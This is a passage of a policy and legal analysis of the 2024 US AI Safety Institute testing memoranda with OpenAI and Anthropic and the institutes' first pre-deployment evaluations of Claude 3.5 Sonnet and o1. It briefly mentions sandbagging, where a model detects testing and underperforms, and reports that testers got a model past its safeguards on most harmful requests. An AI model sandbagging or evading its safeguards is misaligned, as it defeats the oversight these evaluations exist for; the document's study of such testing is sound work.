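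In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave both institutes an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept its predecessor's name and was not from the largest class of Claude models. Anthropic evidently didn't limit its submissions to models with new names or to its largest ones. This is only weak evidence of what the memorandum required, because Anthropic may have shared more than it had to.

A later arrangement also leaves unclear which models it covers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which participating developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A small group of national security officials is to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and models that meet its threshold will be covered. Officials will therefore have a threshold to apply, whereas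 outsiders can't tell whether the 2024 memoranda set one.

NIST's wording, "prior to" public release, also sets no minimum lead time, so a company could comply by giving testers access the evening before a launch. The institute needs far longer for an uplift study than for a set of multiple-choice questions. Haven thought the companies would have to know the institute's testing timelines and build regular submission points into their development cycles.

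If testers get access early, the company may keep training the model afterward, and their results will then describe a version that nobody will use. Access just before launch avoids that problem but leaves no time to fix anything. An agreement could provide for two rounds of testing or require the company to report later changes, but no public source shows whether either memorandum does. The access periods in the first tests don't show what the companies were obliged to give. Even the 2026 order, which does contain a number, sets only a maximum of "up to 30 days" of access before release, so a company could give three.

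NIST also gave no end date for the institute's access to a model after its release. A company might continue this special access for as long as it sells the model, or end it after the first round of tests.

### What the testers could see

The tests that evaluators can run depend on their form of access. Knight, the former adviser to the institute, told Frazier and colleagues that testers who work through a web interface or an API use the model as an ordinary user would, which reveals nothing about how it works. She said pre-deployment testing usually involves non-disclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding to keep any shared secrets confidential. Her remark does not show that the 2024 memoranda cover more than chat access, because she was answering a general question and an unreleased model is a commercial secret even when testers can only chat with it.

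Public sources do not show whether the companies agreed to give the institute versions of their models without refusals. Access to models with reduced safeguards matters most for research on weapons. Knight said that tests on models without proper safeguards had drawn out "quite significant harm", although she knew of no case where AI added enough to existing dangers to warrant extreme precautions.

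Another gap concerns reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model two weeks after NIST's announcement. The company knew the release was coming, but the government's negotiators may not have thought to ask for the traces. Traces can help testers spot sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms. Knight warned that they are an unreliable record, because a model may settle on an answer first and then construct a justification. Even so, they give testers more evidence than the final answer alone.

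With the weights, the institute could run a model on government computers, retrain it to stop refusing, and ask classified questions without the company seeing them. Both companies had refused to give their weights to the British in 2023, and nothing public suggests that they were more willing a year later. Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) is poor evidence that anyone had promised the institute access to a model's internals. It reported, four weeks before the announcement, that the institute would rely on companies showing "what's under the hood" of their next systems, though the institute could only encourage them to do so. In the CSIS interview behind that story, Allen used the phrase while asking Kelly about the executive order's reporting rule.

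### Which dangers

NIST referred only to "a range of risk areas". Two months later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) gave a more specific list. It was Biden's directive to federal agencies, and no company was a party to it. It told the institute to lead unclassified testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", and assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. The institute was also to look, "as appropriate", at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

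The directive is good evidence of what the government wanted to test in October 2024, but it can't show what OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted in August, because a president can't add terms to an agreement by instructing his own staff. The directive also differs from Knight's account of the institute's work, which included nuclear threats and the use of models to develop other AI models. Biden's list has no separate entry for AI research, although "system autonomy" or the catch-all for other risks could cover it. If a company objected that its memorandum didn't cover a test for political bias, for example, nobody could settle the dispute from public sources.

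Biden also gave the institute 180 days, until late April 2025, to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models before their public deployment, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). One model from each of the two signatories would have been enough. Because the testing was voluntary, the institute could meet this target only if the companies cooperated.

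### Who would learn the results

NIST said the institute planned to give the companies feedback but did not mention a public report. Haven expected the institute to publish its tools and results anyway, because NIST has a long tradition of public reporting. She noted that the companies had no duty to disclose safety problems, although OpenAI already issued a "system card" on safety testing with each model. Kelly told CSIS that her office's draft guidance of July 2024 "doubles down on the need for transparency" about what developers test.

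None of this settles whether the institute could publish a damaging result over a company's objection. It is also unclear whether the institute would have the right to stop a company from quoting one reassuring line from a confidential assessment in its launch material, or to publish the rest of the assessment in response. In 2026, some developers published terms on such points for private evaluators.

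Kelly planned to draw on the defense and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise, and on the Departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Energy for biological risks. Experts can help design a test without seeing the model's answers, but they have to read the answers to judge whether they are dangerous. According to the Department of Energy's agreement with Commerce, Biden had already told the two departments to coordinate on testing environments for AI. In October he went further, directing the institute to lead testing "on behalf of the United States Government" and other agencies to build up classified testing of their own.

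The recipient named in the memoranda determines how much of this the companies had agreed to. If it is the institute alone, another agency would presumably need the company's consent or its own agreement with the company to receive results. If it is the government in general, results could reach officials the company had never dealt with, subject to the secrecy statutes.

The British institute was the only foreign body NIST named, and NIST mentioned it only in connection with feedback. Knight described the exchange of information among the world's safety institutes as "very coordinated" and said they had good reason to align their tests, so that companies would not face ten different evaluations in ten countries. She mostly described sharing methods. Comparing test questions with another government poses little risk to a developer, but a foreign government could learn from test results what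 an unreleased American product can do. The memoranda could well permit the sharing of methods but restrict the sharing of results.

### After a bad result

When the companies signed, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump administration on AI, asked what would follow an adverse finding. The public sources mention the institute's planned feedback, but not whether a company had to reply, whether the institute could warn other agencies or the public, or whether anyone would test the model again after a fix. An agreement can settle all of this without giving the government a veto. For example, the company could promise to answer serious findings in writing before it launches the model. The parties would need to define "serious" before the test, because afterwards a company trying to launch its product would have strong reason to dispute the definition.

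An answer of sorts came in 2026, outside the memoranda, when the White House intervened in the deployment of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with capabilities relevant to national security. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials had no specific authority to block the model and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, but that risked worsening its already patchy relationship with the government. Ball called the result "informal" and "highly improvised" licensing.

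The intervention suggests that a company can face consequences even when no public rule provides for any. The Next Web described the government's testing arrangement that year as voluntary, with no statutory basis or power to block a release. Even so, a request from the White House can be very hard to refuse. A developer might reasonably prefer a written rule, even a fairly strict one, to that kind of discretion. OpenAI proposed its own rule in June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the institute was by then called, would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not "approve or block deployments".

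The public sources don't say how either side could leave. Exit terms matter most for what the institute already holds, such as unpublished results and notes on how a model works. The company would want its secrets protected after the agreement ended, and the institute would want to keep using what it had learned. Future models depend less on these terms, because a company that has promised only a framework can stop offering models without terminating anything. The government could have left too. Axios reported that the institute went through significant changes early in Trump's second term and that people expected it to shift from safety to accelerating AI, yet it continued to test models. Both memoranda had newer versions by May 2026, but it is not public whether the 2024 texts had expired or the parties replaced them early.

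### Terms that NIST had already written

In December 2023, NIST already had a template for such terms. It was a CRADA, the more formal kind of research contract, for members of NIST's AI safety consortium, which OpenAI and Anthropic later joined. NIST has since broadened the consortium's aims and renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

Under the template, a member marks the information it considers proprietary, so both sides know what NIST has to protect. Drafts go through a 30-day review before publication, and a party that wants to leave gives 30 days' notice. If the same review period applied to the institute's reports, a report finished a week before a model's launch could appear about three weeks after the public began using the model. The review would give the company time to catch an accidental disclosure, but the first customers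 would not have the findings when they started using the model.

Article 4.6 of the template leaves national-security testing of specific models to separate agreements. So eight months before it announced the memoranda, NIST already expected to handle this kind of testing outside the consortium. The memoranda look like those separate agreements, though no public source makes the connection. The template does not show what the memoranda contain, because NIST wrote it for joint research among many organizations and excluded the kind of testing the memoranda were for. OpenAI and Anthropic may have obtained a longer review period, a right to remove passages from a report, or no terms on publication.

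NIST's template non-disclosure agreement requires NIST to protect information only if the company supplies it in writing and labels it "confidential". If the company shares information orally, it has 30 days to send a written summary with the same label. The agreement expires after one year. These rules suit document sharing better than model testing. When a government tester gets a model to produce a dangerous recipe, the company has not supplied that answer in writing or labelled it, and it is unclear who should count as having disclosed it. A good testing agreement would specify who controls the model's outputs and the scores based on them.

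### A model that stays inside the company

The memoranda's vaguest terms, "major new models" and "public release", matter most when a company has not released its best model. Suppose a developer finishes a strong model in January and gives it only to its own staff, who use it for six months to write code and run experiments. In July it releases a smaller, cheaper version. The institute's access to each model would depend on how one reads those two terms.

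| Reading of NIST's words | The large internal model | The smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Any big jump in capability is major, and a model needs no planned release | Access from January | Access before July, if it is also a big jump |
| A major model is a big jump in capability that the company intends to release | No access | Access before July, if it is well ahead of earlier public models |
| A major model is a flagship that the company intends to release | No access | Perhaps none until July, when anyone can use it |
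| Releasing the smaller version counts as releasing the large one too | Access at some point before July | Access before July |

The first reading would be the most useful to the government, but it fits the phrase "their public release" poorly. The second fits the words best, but it would give the institute access to the weaker of the two models after the stronger one had been in use for up to six months. The last reading could in principle give the institute plenty of time, but "before July" could mean the final week of June.

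It is also unclear what counts as a "public release" if the company lets a few customers try the smaller version in April. The institute should have access before April if that trial counts, but if only general sale counts, those customers could have access three months before the government. Neither the "pre-release testing" in Altman's post, as SC Media quoted it, nor the "widespread deployment" in Clark's statement to MeriTalk clearly covers use by a company's own staff.

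Testing the smaller version would not replace testing the larger one. If the small model can't plan a cyberattack, the large one may still be able to, and thieves or a disloyal employee could misuse it even without a public release. The staff may also have used it to build the company's next model. Knight said this was one of the dangers the institute was looking for, but in this example the institute would get involved after much of the work was done.

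Something similar has since happened on a shorter timescale. Dave Kasten, commenting in Transformer on the June 2026 order, said Anthropic had released Mythos internally "about a month before the US government knew of it". He thought the order's 30-day review period was a reasonable compromise and the government's view into internal deployments was the bigger question. Because the review period is counted back from release, the order would give officials in the earlier example access to the smaller model in June at the earliest, five months after staff got the larger one.

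Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a broader complaint about the framework that followed the order. Only the participating companies would see the framework's details, and she said that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". She meant the public, but under most readings of the 2024 memoranda, the AI Safety Institute could also have been unaware.

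No public source describes the memoranda as covering models that a company uses only internally, or company data on how much AI speeds up its research. Even if the institute could test every internal model, it would still need that data. A test can show that a model is able to write a piece of research code, but finding out whether the company's research is moving faster requires its records of how long experiments take, where projects get stuck and how much of the work still needs people.

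Companies sometimes publish such figures when it suits them. Transformer noted that by June 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. But a share of code is a weak measure of speed. The same issue of Transformer described research by Mert Demirer of MIT and others, who found that programmers using AI created or edited three times as many files, while software releases rose by only 30%. If AI research had a similar bottleneck, the 80% figure would greatly overstate how much AI had sped up the work. The institute would need the company's internal records to check this. In NIST's announcement, the closest thing to a basis for requesting them is the general line about collaborative research.

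## The legal force of the memoranda and the protection of company information

Even if a memorandum lets the institute ask for such records, the company may be free to refuse. Most accounts treat the memoranda as non-binding. That is probably correct for access to models, but the usual evidence is weaker than it seems.

The label "memorandum" is one piece of evidence that the agreements were not binding. NIST's own table describes memoranda of understanding as non-binding, and some other federal laboratories take the same view. Jefferson Lab's *Memorandum of Agreement / Memorandum of Understanding*, the policy of a national physics laboratory, says that such agreements "are not intended to be binding contracts", though it doesn't govern NIST. TechRepublic called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements" the day after the announcement, but its reporter had not seen the text and was apparently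 just explaining the term.

OpenAI's own description is better evidence, because OpenAI is a party. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company entered "voluntary agreements" with both institutes. But "voluntary" may only mean that nobody forced OpenAI to sign, which is true of nearly every contract. NIST's lack of regulatory power also shows little, because although NIST could not have imposed testing on the companies, an agency doesn't need regulatory power to make a contract. In March 2026, CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data without exposing it, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

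### When a memorandum is a contract

American courts can treat an agreement as a contract whatever its title. In *Trauma Service Group v. United States* (1997), a medical company that had supplied staff to an Army hospital under a memorandum of agreement sought repayment of an X-ray technician's salary from the government. The Federal Circuit ruled against the company because the memorandum didn't promise that payment. But the court added that any agreement can be a contract with the government if both sides intend to make one, each gives something in exchange, and the official who agrees to it has actual authority to bind the government.

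The memoranda could meet these requirements. The companies would supply access, the institute would supply testing and advice, and someone at the Commerce Department presumably had the authority to sign. Intent is the doubtful requirement. A sentence stating that the memorandum creates no legal obligations would probably settle it, but outsiders can't check whether the memoranda include one. The title doesn't settle it, because the Commerce Department's *Model Special Studies Agreement (Non-Federal)*, a form for outside parties buying from the department, is also headed "Memorandum of Understanding".

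The Federal Circuit ruled on a closer parallel, *Anchorage v. United States* (2024), less than four months after NIST's announcement. In 2003 the city of Anchorage, Alaska, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Maritime Administration, a federal agency, to expand the city's port. The work was badly flawed, and a trial court awarded the city about $367 million, mostly because the agency had not delivered a port free of defects. The appeals court treated the memorandum as a contract but threw out that finding, because the memorandum did not state what the agency was to build, by when or at what cost. Either side could also leave on 90 days' notice, and the court reasoned that the agency couldn't have promised a finished structure while it was free to leave for any reason.

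Anchorage did better with a second memorandum, signed in 2011. The agency had settled its contractor's claims for about $11.3 million without consulting the city, and the appeals court upheld the finding that this broke the agreement. In July 2026 the government agreed to pay $180 million to end the whole case, according to the Justice Department's *United States to Pay $180 Million to Municipality of Anchorage, Alaska* (2026). The settlement did not decide what either memorandum required.

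Going by NIST's description, the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the one from 2003. The phrase "major new models" does not identify a model, a version or a date. Both texts probably have a termination provision too, although it may limit the grounds for leaving. A court that found that a memorandum about expanding a port created no duty to build one is unlikely to find that a "framework" obliges Anthropic to hand over a particular Claude model. The unpublished text may be more precise.

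Altman's post about "pre-release testing of our future models" probably wouldn't supply the missing term. In the Anchorage case, the Federal Circuit refused to let officials' testimony about what they had understood add terms to the written agreement. Evidence from the time can help confirm what a clause means, but it can't add a clause that the parties left out. Courts do sometimes infer a contract from how the parties behave, but only if there are signs of a shared understanding that both sides were bound, so sharing earlier models probably doesn't commit a company to sharing later ones.

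The access terms quite possibly state only intentions, while other clauses are binding. A confidentiality clause is the most likely to be binding, because a company would want it settled before showing anything to the government. Courts have enforced such terms in CRADAs. *Air Force Found Liable for Breach* (2009), a summary by the law firm Venable, describes a ruling that the Air Force broke a CRADA by disclosing a company's protected information. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software v. United States* (2011), the Court of Federal Claims then based damages on the value of what the company had lost. The same court repeated in *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013) that a CRADA with the Army was a contract.

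A company might have more trouble with a memorandum, even one containing real promises. The local government of St. Bernard Parish in Louisiana sued over a signed agreement that obliged the federal government to help repair damage from Hurricane Katrina. According to Crowell & Moring's *Uncooperative* (2017), the court dismissed the case because the agreement did not contemplate money damages. That left the court without jurisdiction under the Tucker Act, the statute that lets people bring contract claims against the United States. OpenAI or Anthropic could meet the same obstacle if its memorandum promises secrecy but does not contemplate money damages for a leak.

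### If a company did not cooperate

If Anthropic finished a new model and didn't offer it to the institute, it would be hard to call this a breach based on NIST's wording. Even if the memorandum contained a firm duty, the government would struggle to calculate damages for a missed test. A court order to provide the model would probably arrive after the launch, when the institute could test it like any other customer. In practice, the institute could only ask again and complain to more senior officials.

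Late access would be even harder to contest, because NIST mentioned no minimum period. The institute could refuse to test at such short notice, or finish its work after the launch.

NIST has not described any further step the institute could take if a company ignored a finding. A written warning could still be damaging evidence in a lawsuit or congressional inquiry if the model later caused the harm that the testers had predicted. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix what testers find. OpenAI reported that it fixed security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product within one business day of hearing about them from the institute. But that repair was quick and customers wanted it, and a company would have much more reason to ignore a finding that would delay a flagship model by two months.

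The other consequences a company would have to fear are informal, such as bad publicity. After Politico's story of April 2024, Anthropic gave the UK AISI its next model within two months, though it may have planned to do so anyway. The threat of legislation was unusually strong when NIST announced the memoranda, because of California's SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, and a company has less reason to prove that voluntary testing works when no bill is close to passing. The government's buying power added little pressure, because the institute didn't control what other departments bought.

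The institute's best leverage is probably its expertise. OpenAI lists access to governments' "national security expertise" among its reasons for cooperating. Private testers mostly lack classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, so a company that stopped working with the institute would have trouble replacing that expertise. The institute has less leverage over a company that has little interest in learning what its model can do.

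### What officials must keep secret

The law sets much firmer rules for what officials may do with the information they receive. Anyone can request the institute's test reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which can mean a company.

Until 2019, courts often asked whether disclosure would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that test in a case about the *Argus Leader*, a newspaper that wanted food-stamp sales figures for individual shops. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information now counts as confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The assurance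 can be implied, and the Court left open whether one is necessary at all. Since 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington had applied the exemption to voluntarily supplied information if the company didn't customarily publish it. A developer that shares information voluntarily is therefore in a good position to keep it confidential under both the old law and the new.

The design of an unreleased model fits the exemption easily. Test results are a harder case because the institute's own staff produce them, although it obtains the model from Anthropic. Anthropic could argue that the scores reveal what its confidential model can do, and a court might well agree. But if the company has already published the same scores in its launch material, it can hardly call them confidential.

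The exemption may protect the memoranda less well. The Justice Department notes that the amount the government pays a supplier reflects the government's own actions, which often weakens a claim that the amount is confidential. No public source mentions any payment under the memoranda, but similar reasoning might apply to whatever the institute promised the companies.

The Trade Secrets Act goes further than the exemption because it punishes officials who reveal company information without legal authority. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers trade secrets, processes, operations and a company's "style of work". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs. The Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, says the government must prove the defendant knew that agency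 policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. It also reports "a wide divergence of views" about how the Act fits with the Freedom of Information Act.

The Act applies to federal officers and employees and a few other named groups, which do not include British testers or most outside contractors. If the US institute showed a company's secrets to either group, the company would have to rely on a separate agreement or, for the British testers, on British law.

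A CRADA would close some of these gaps. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, the government may never disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that a company supplies during the work. The five-year protection that NIST advertises covers the results of the joint work. The laboratory's director may withhold these results from the public, and exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. Test scores could qualify, which would address the weak point in the fourth exemption. For some kinds of information, such as nuclear technology, the agency can authorize protection for up to 30 years.

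The memoranda might already have this protection despite their name. The U.S. Code defines a CRADA broadly, as "any agreement" in which a federal laboratory and an outside party both contribute to "specified research or development efforts". Joint study of an unreleased model comes close to meeting that definition. However, NIST's announcement did not specify any research project, and NIST normally treats memoranda and CRADAs as different instruments. It had a CRADA template for its AI consortium by December 2023, so it could easily have called its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic CRADAs if it had wanted them to be.

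The resulting duties look unequal, because an official who leaks a finding can go to prison, while nothing in the public record suggests any legal penalty for a company that withholds a model. But the imbalance is easy to exaggerate, since the Trade Secrets Act protects every business that gives confidential information to a federal agency and was not a special favour to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Without such protection, they would have shown the institute very little.

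The imbalance is most harmful when testers find a serious danger and the company releases the model anyway. The Act's wording is so broad that a careful official without clear authority might not risk giving the public even a general warning. The parties could fix much of this with a clause letting the institute publish a short summary of serious findings that the company had not resolved. This would expose few trade secrets, although the companies would have to give up some control over their publicity.

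### The reporting rule and its end

President Biden's 2023 executive order had addressed part of the same problem by requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Kelly told CSIS that the government would keep the companies' reports confidential, so the public would have learned no more from them than it has from the memoranda.

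Training a very large model would have triggered the reporting duty, even if the company never planned to release the model. The memoranda may not cover such a model. But under the reporting rule, officials would have received a report on the company's own tests and had no right to test the model themselves. The rule would also have missed smaller models with surprising skills, which Kelly wanted her institute to examine.

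The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed regulations in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to use the Defense Production Act for AI reporting, though the Act itself remained law.

The memoranda outlasted the reporting rule. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the institute on evaluations "for more than a year", a period that includes the change of president. This shows that a duty resting on an executive order can disappear faster than a voluntary agreement that both sides find useful. It doesn't show that voluntary arrangements are generally more durable, because Congress could have put the reporting duty in a statute, which a new president can't revoke on his first day.

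### Voluntary or compulsory access

The easiest advantage of voluntary terms to demonstrate is speed. The institute took shape in February 2024 and had agreements with two leading developers by the end of August. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not finish its rule in the nearly fifteen months before Trump revoked the order. But the institute may have been faster partly because the parties put off the difficult questions.

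Supporters also expect a willing company to be more candid. A company under compulsion might send only what the law required and have a lawyer in every meeting. OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration "can go deeper" than a single test before each launch, and it describes roughly weekly meetings with the British institute in the summer of 2025. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's account of its own conduct. A law could also set a minimum and leave closer cooperation to voluntary agreement.

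Kelly told CSIS that what was true of AI that summer might not be true in six months, so her office would have to keep revising its guidance. The 10²⁶ threshold, for example, could go out of date. Congress could let an agency update the number, and the agency would normally have to do so in public. When two parties revise an unpublished memorandum, they can weaken it without anyone else noticing.

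The main objection to voluntary testing is that it covers only the companies that agree to it. Google and Meta did not sign memoranda in August 2024, and a less careful developer could have stayed out permanently. Defenders can point to the number of companies that have joined later pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but warned that it left other questions unanswered. "Morally binding" is an accurate description, since nobody can enforce the commitment in court.

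The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when it could ask for verifiable evidence. The memoranda partly answer this, because government testers no longer have to take a company's word for what its model can do. The public still has to trust both the company and the testers. Compulsory access wouldn't change that by itself, since a law could force a company to share its model and still keep the results secret, as the 2023 reporting rule would have done.

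Haven argued for enforceable standards by citing transport and aviation, where she thought they had built trust and improved safety. But aviation inspectors know much more about what makes an aircraft safe than AI testers know about what makes a model safe. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) found that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing. An agency that can't tell which test scores indicate danger will struggle to decide which models may go on sale.

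That argument is strong against compulsory approval but weak against compulsory access. Inspectors can have a right to examine a model before anyone agrees on the standard it must meet, and their findings would help to set that standard. OpenAI itself proposed such a system in June 2026, with mandatory evaluations but no power to block a release. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it does not give state officials a right to test models before release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The federal government was still negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models in the summer of 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards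 for new models*.

The US AISI would also need staff to use any right of access. With its small starting budget, it could hardly have tested every frontier model thoroughly in 2024, even if the law had required every developer to provide one for testing.

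## The first tests under the memoranda, October to December 2024

In 2024 the US AISI published tests of one model from each company that had signed a memorandum, and it ran both tests with the UK AISI. Anthropic released the first model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. These findings are the best evidence of what "access" meant in practice.

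### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

According to the official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, staff tested the model during "a limited period of pre-deployment access" and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. The summary does not give the length of the period. In that time, according to the institutes' longer technical report, staff had to run trial versions of the tests on practice tasks, look for faults in the set-up, adjust their prompts and software, run the full tests and write up the results. A single attempt at one of the machine-learning tasks could take up to ten hours, so the whole exercise probably needed at least several days.

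The testers used the model through an API, and nothing in their description suggests that they had the weights or could retrain it. They tested its built-in refusals and do not mention having a version without them. They call what they tested a "pre-deployment version" and warn that an updated model might give different results. Elsewhere in the report, they identify it as the model in Anthropic's public API and give its release date as 10 October, probably by mistake, since the actual release was twelve days later. It is unclear from the report whether they tested exactly the model that customers later got.

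For many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual machine and included the result in the next message. This continued until the model finished or ran out of time or messages. The institutes compared the model's scores with those of three models already on the market: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early release of o1.

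In biology, the US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Sonnet scored well below PhD-level experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about the same as them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when the testers gave it software for handling them. Without the software, it did significantly worse than the experts. The published tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. The UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings without giving a reason.

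Both institutes tested hacking with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which its own staff and outside experts had written privately. The model solved 90% of the challenges at the "technical non-expert" level (such as a software engineer who knows little about security) and 36% at the "apprentice" level (one to three years in the profession). British staff also gave the model help on challenges it had failed. In one, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third even with hints. On Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, the US AISI found no measurable difference between the upgraded Sonnet and the best comparison model.

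The third subject was software and AI development. The US AISI gave the model nine machine-learning systems to improve and scored the results from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best that people had achieved). The model averaged 57%, but its lead over the June version was not statistically significant. The UK AISI set its own software and reasoning tasks, about half of them adapted from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The UK institute acknowledged that its staff had not run every task the intended number of times and may have counted some technical failures as failures by the model.

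Despite the safeguards, the US AISI got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests it tried, in every category. The UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and found that some weaknesses in the June version remained. Both institutes said these results were consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

The testers acknowledged that users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards, because users would have more time. The testers had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, so a well-funded user might get more out of the model.

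### OpenAI's o1

The o1 tests went less smoothly. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again describe a "limited period of access", this time to an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and ran all the tests. Problems remained, so they fixed more of them and reran all the tests. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of them.

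In British tests on a large set of tasks that involved possibly faulty tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. The gap likely came from a problem with the early version of o1 that the testers used, or with how it worked with their software, since OpenAI's new flagship was unlikely to be that much worse than its predecessor.

The early version also lacked "the full set of mitigations" planned for the public release. The institutes did not report which protections were missing or whether the model still refused dangerous requests, so it is unclear whether this was the kind of reduced-safeguard model that testers ask for. They did not test safeguards in this round and gave no reason, but they would have learned little about the final protections from testing unfinished ones.

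The institutes otherwise divided the work as before, and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography. No model in either round solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The technical report is inconsistent about o1's apprentice-level score on the British cyber tests. Its opening summary of the tests gives 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet, but its results section gives 36%. The lower figure is probably right, since it also appears in the official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

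When the US AISI scored single answers to its biology questions, o1 matched the experts only at reading tables. It also matched them on the 33 cloning questions when the institute let it use software tools, asked each question 20 times and scored its most frequent answer. The institute then rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores mostly fell, although many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one. The US AISI remained uncertain what these results meant for real-world risk. The UK AISI again did not publish its biology results.

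The table gives the main scores from the two rounds, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British hacking challenges, non-expert level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| British hacking challenges, apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning systems | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
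| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

These scores are no guide to current models, and they weren't very stable even in 2024. The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet in both rounds, and its score on the British apprentice challenges rose from 36% (five of 14) to 46% (six of 13) in a month. On the machine-learning tasks its score fell from 57% to 49%, after the US AISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. A ten-point gap between two models on tests like these therefore doesn't mean much. The institutes concluded only that o1 was largely on par with the comparison models, except on the cryptography challenges.

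### What the tests show about the terms

Both companies gave the institutes a major model before release, which was the main purpose of the memoranda. The "limited period" for testing could reflect a term in the memoranda or just the time the company had left before launch. For o1, the period was too short for the UK AISI, which cited "time constraints" when it declined to estimate the most that the model could do.

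The o1 tests partly show who else in government could see the results. Cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts at the challenges. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. So either OpenAI's memorandum allowed the US AISI to show a model's output to other agencies, or OpenAI agreed to it separately. The institutes mentioned no such help with Sonnet, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic had accepted the same arrangement.

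Cooperation with the UK AISI also went beyond the feedback mentioned in NIST's August announcement. The two institutes ran separate tests but helped each other with methods and interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) described the Sonnet publication as the first time they had shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release.

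The Sonnet report also refers directly to the companies' agreements, stating that the institutes planned "more extensive post-deployment evaluations as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". This is better evidence that access after release was meant to be useful than NIST's announcement is. The o1 report reuses much of the same text but omits this sentence. The institutes may have dropped the plan or just trimmed the paragraph. NIST's list of the institute's news includes no later evaluation of either model.

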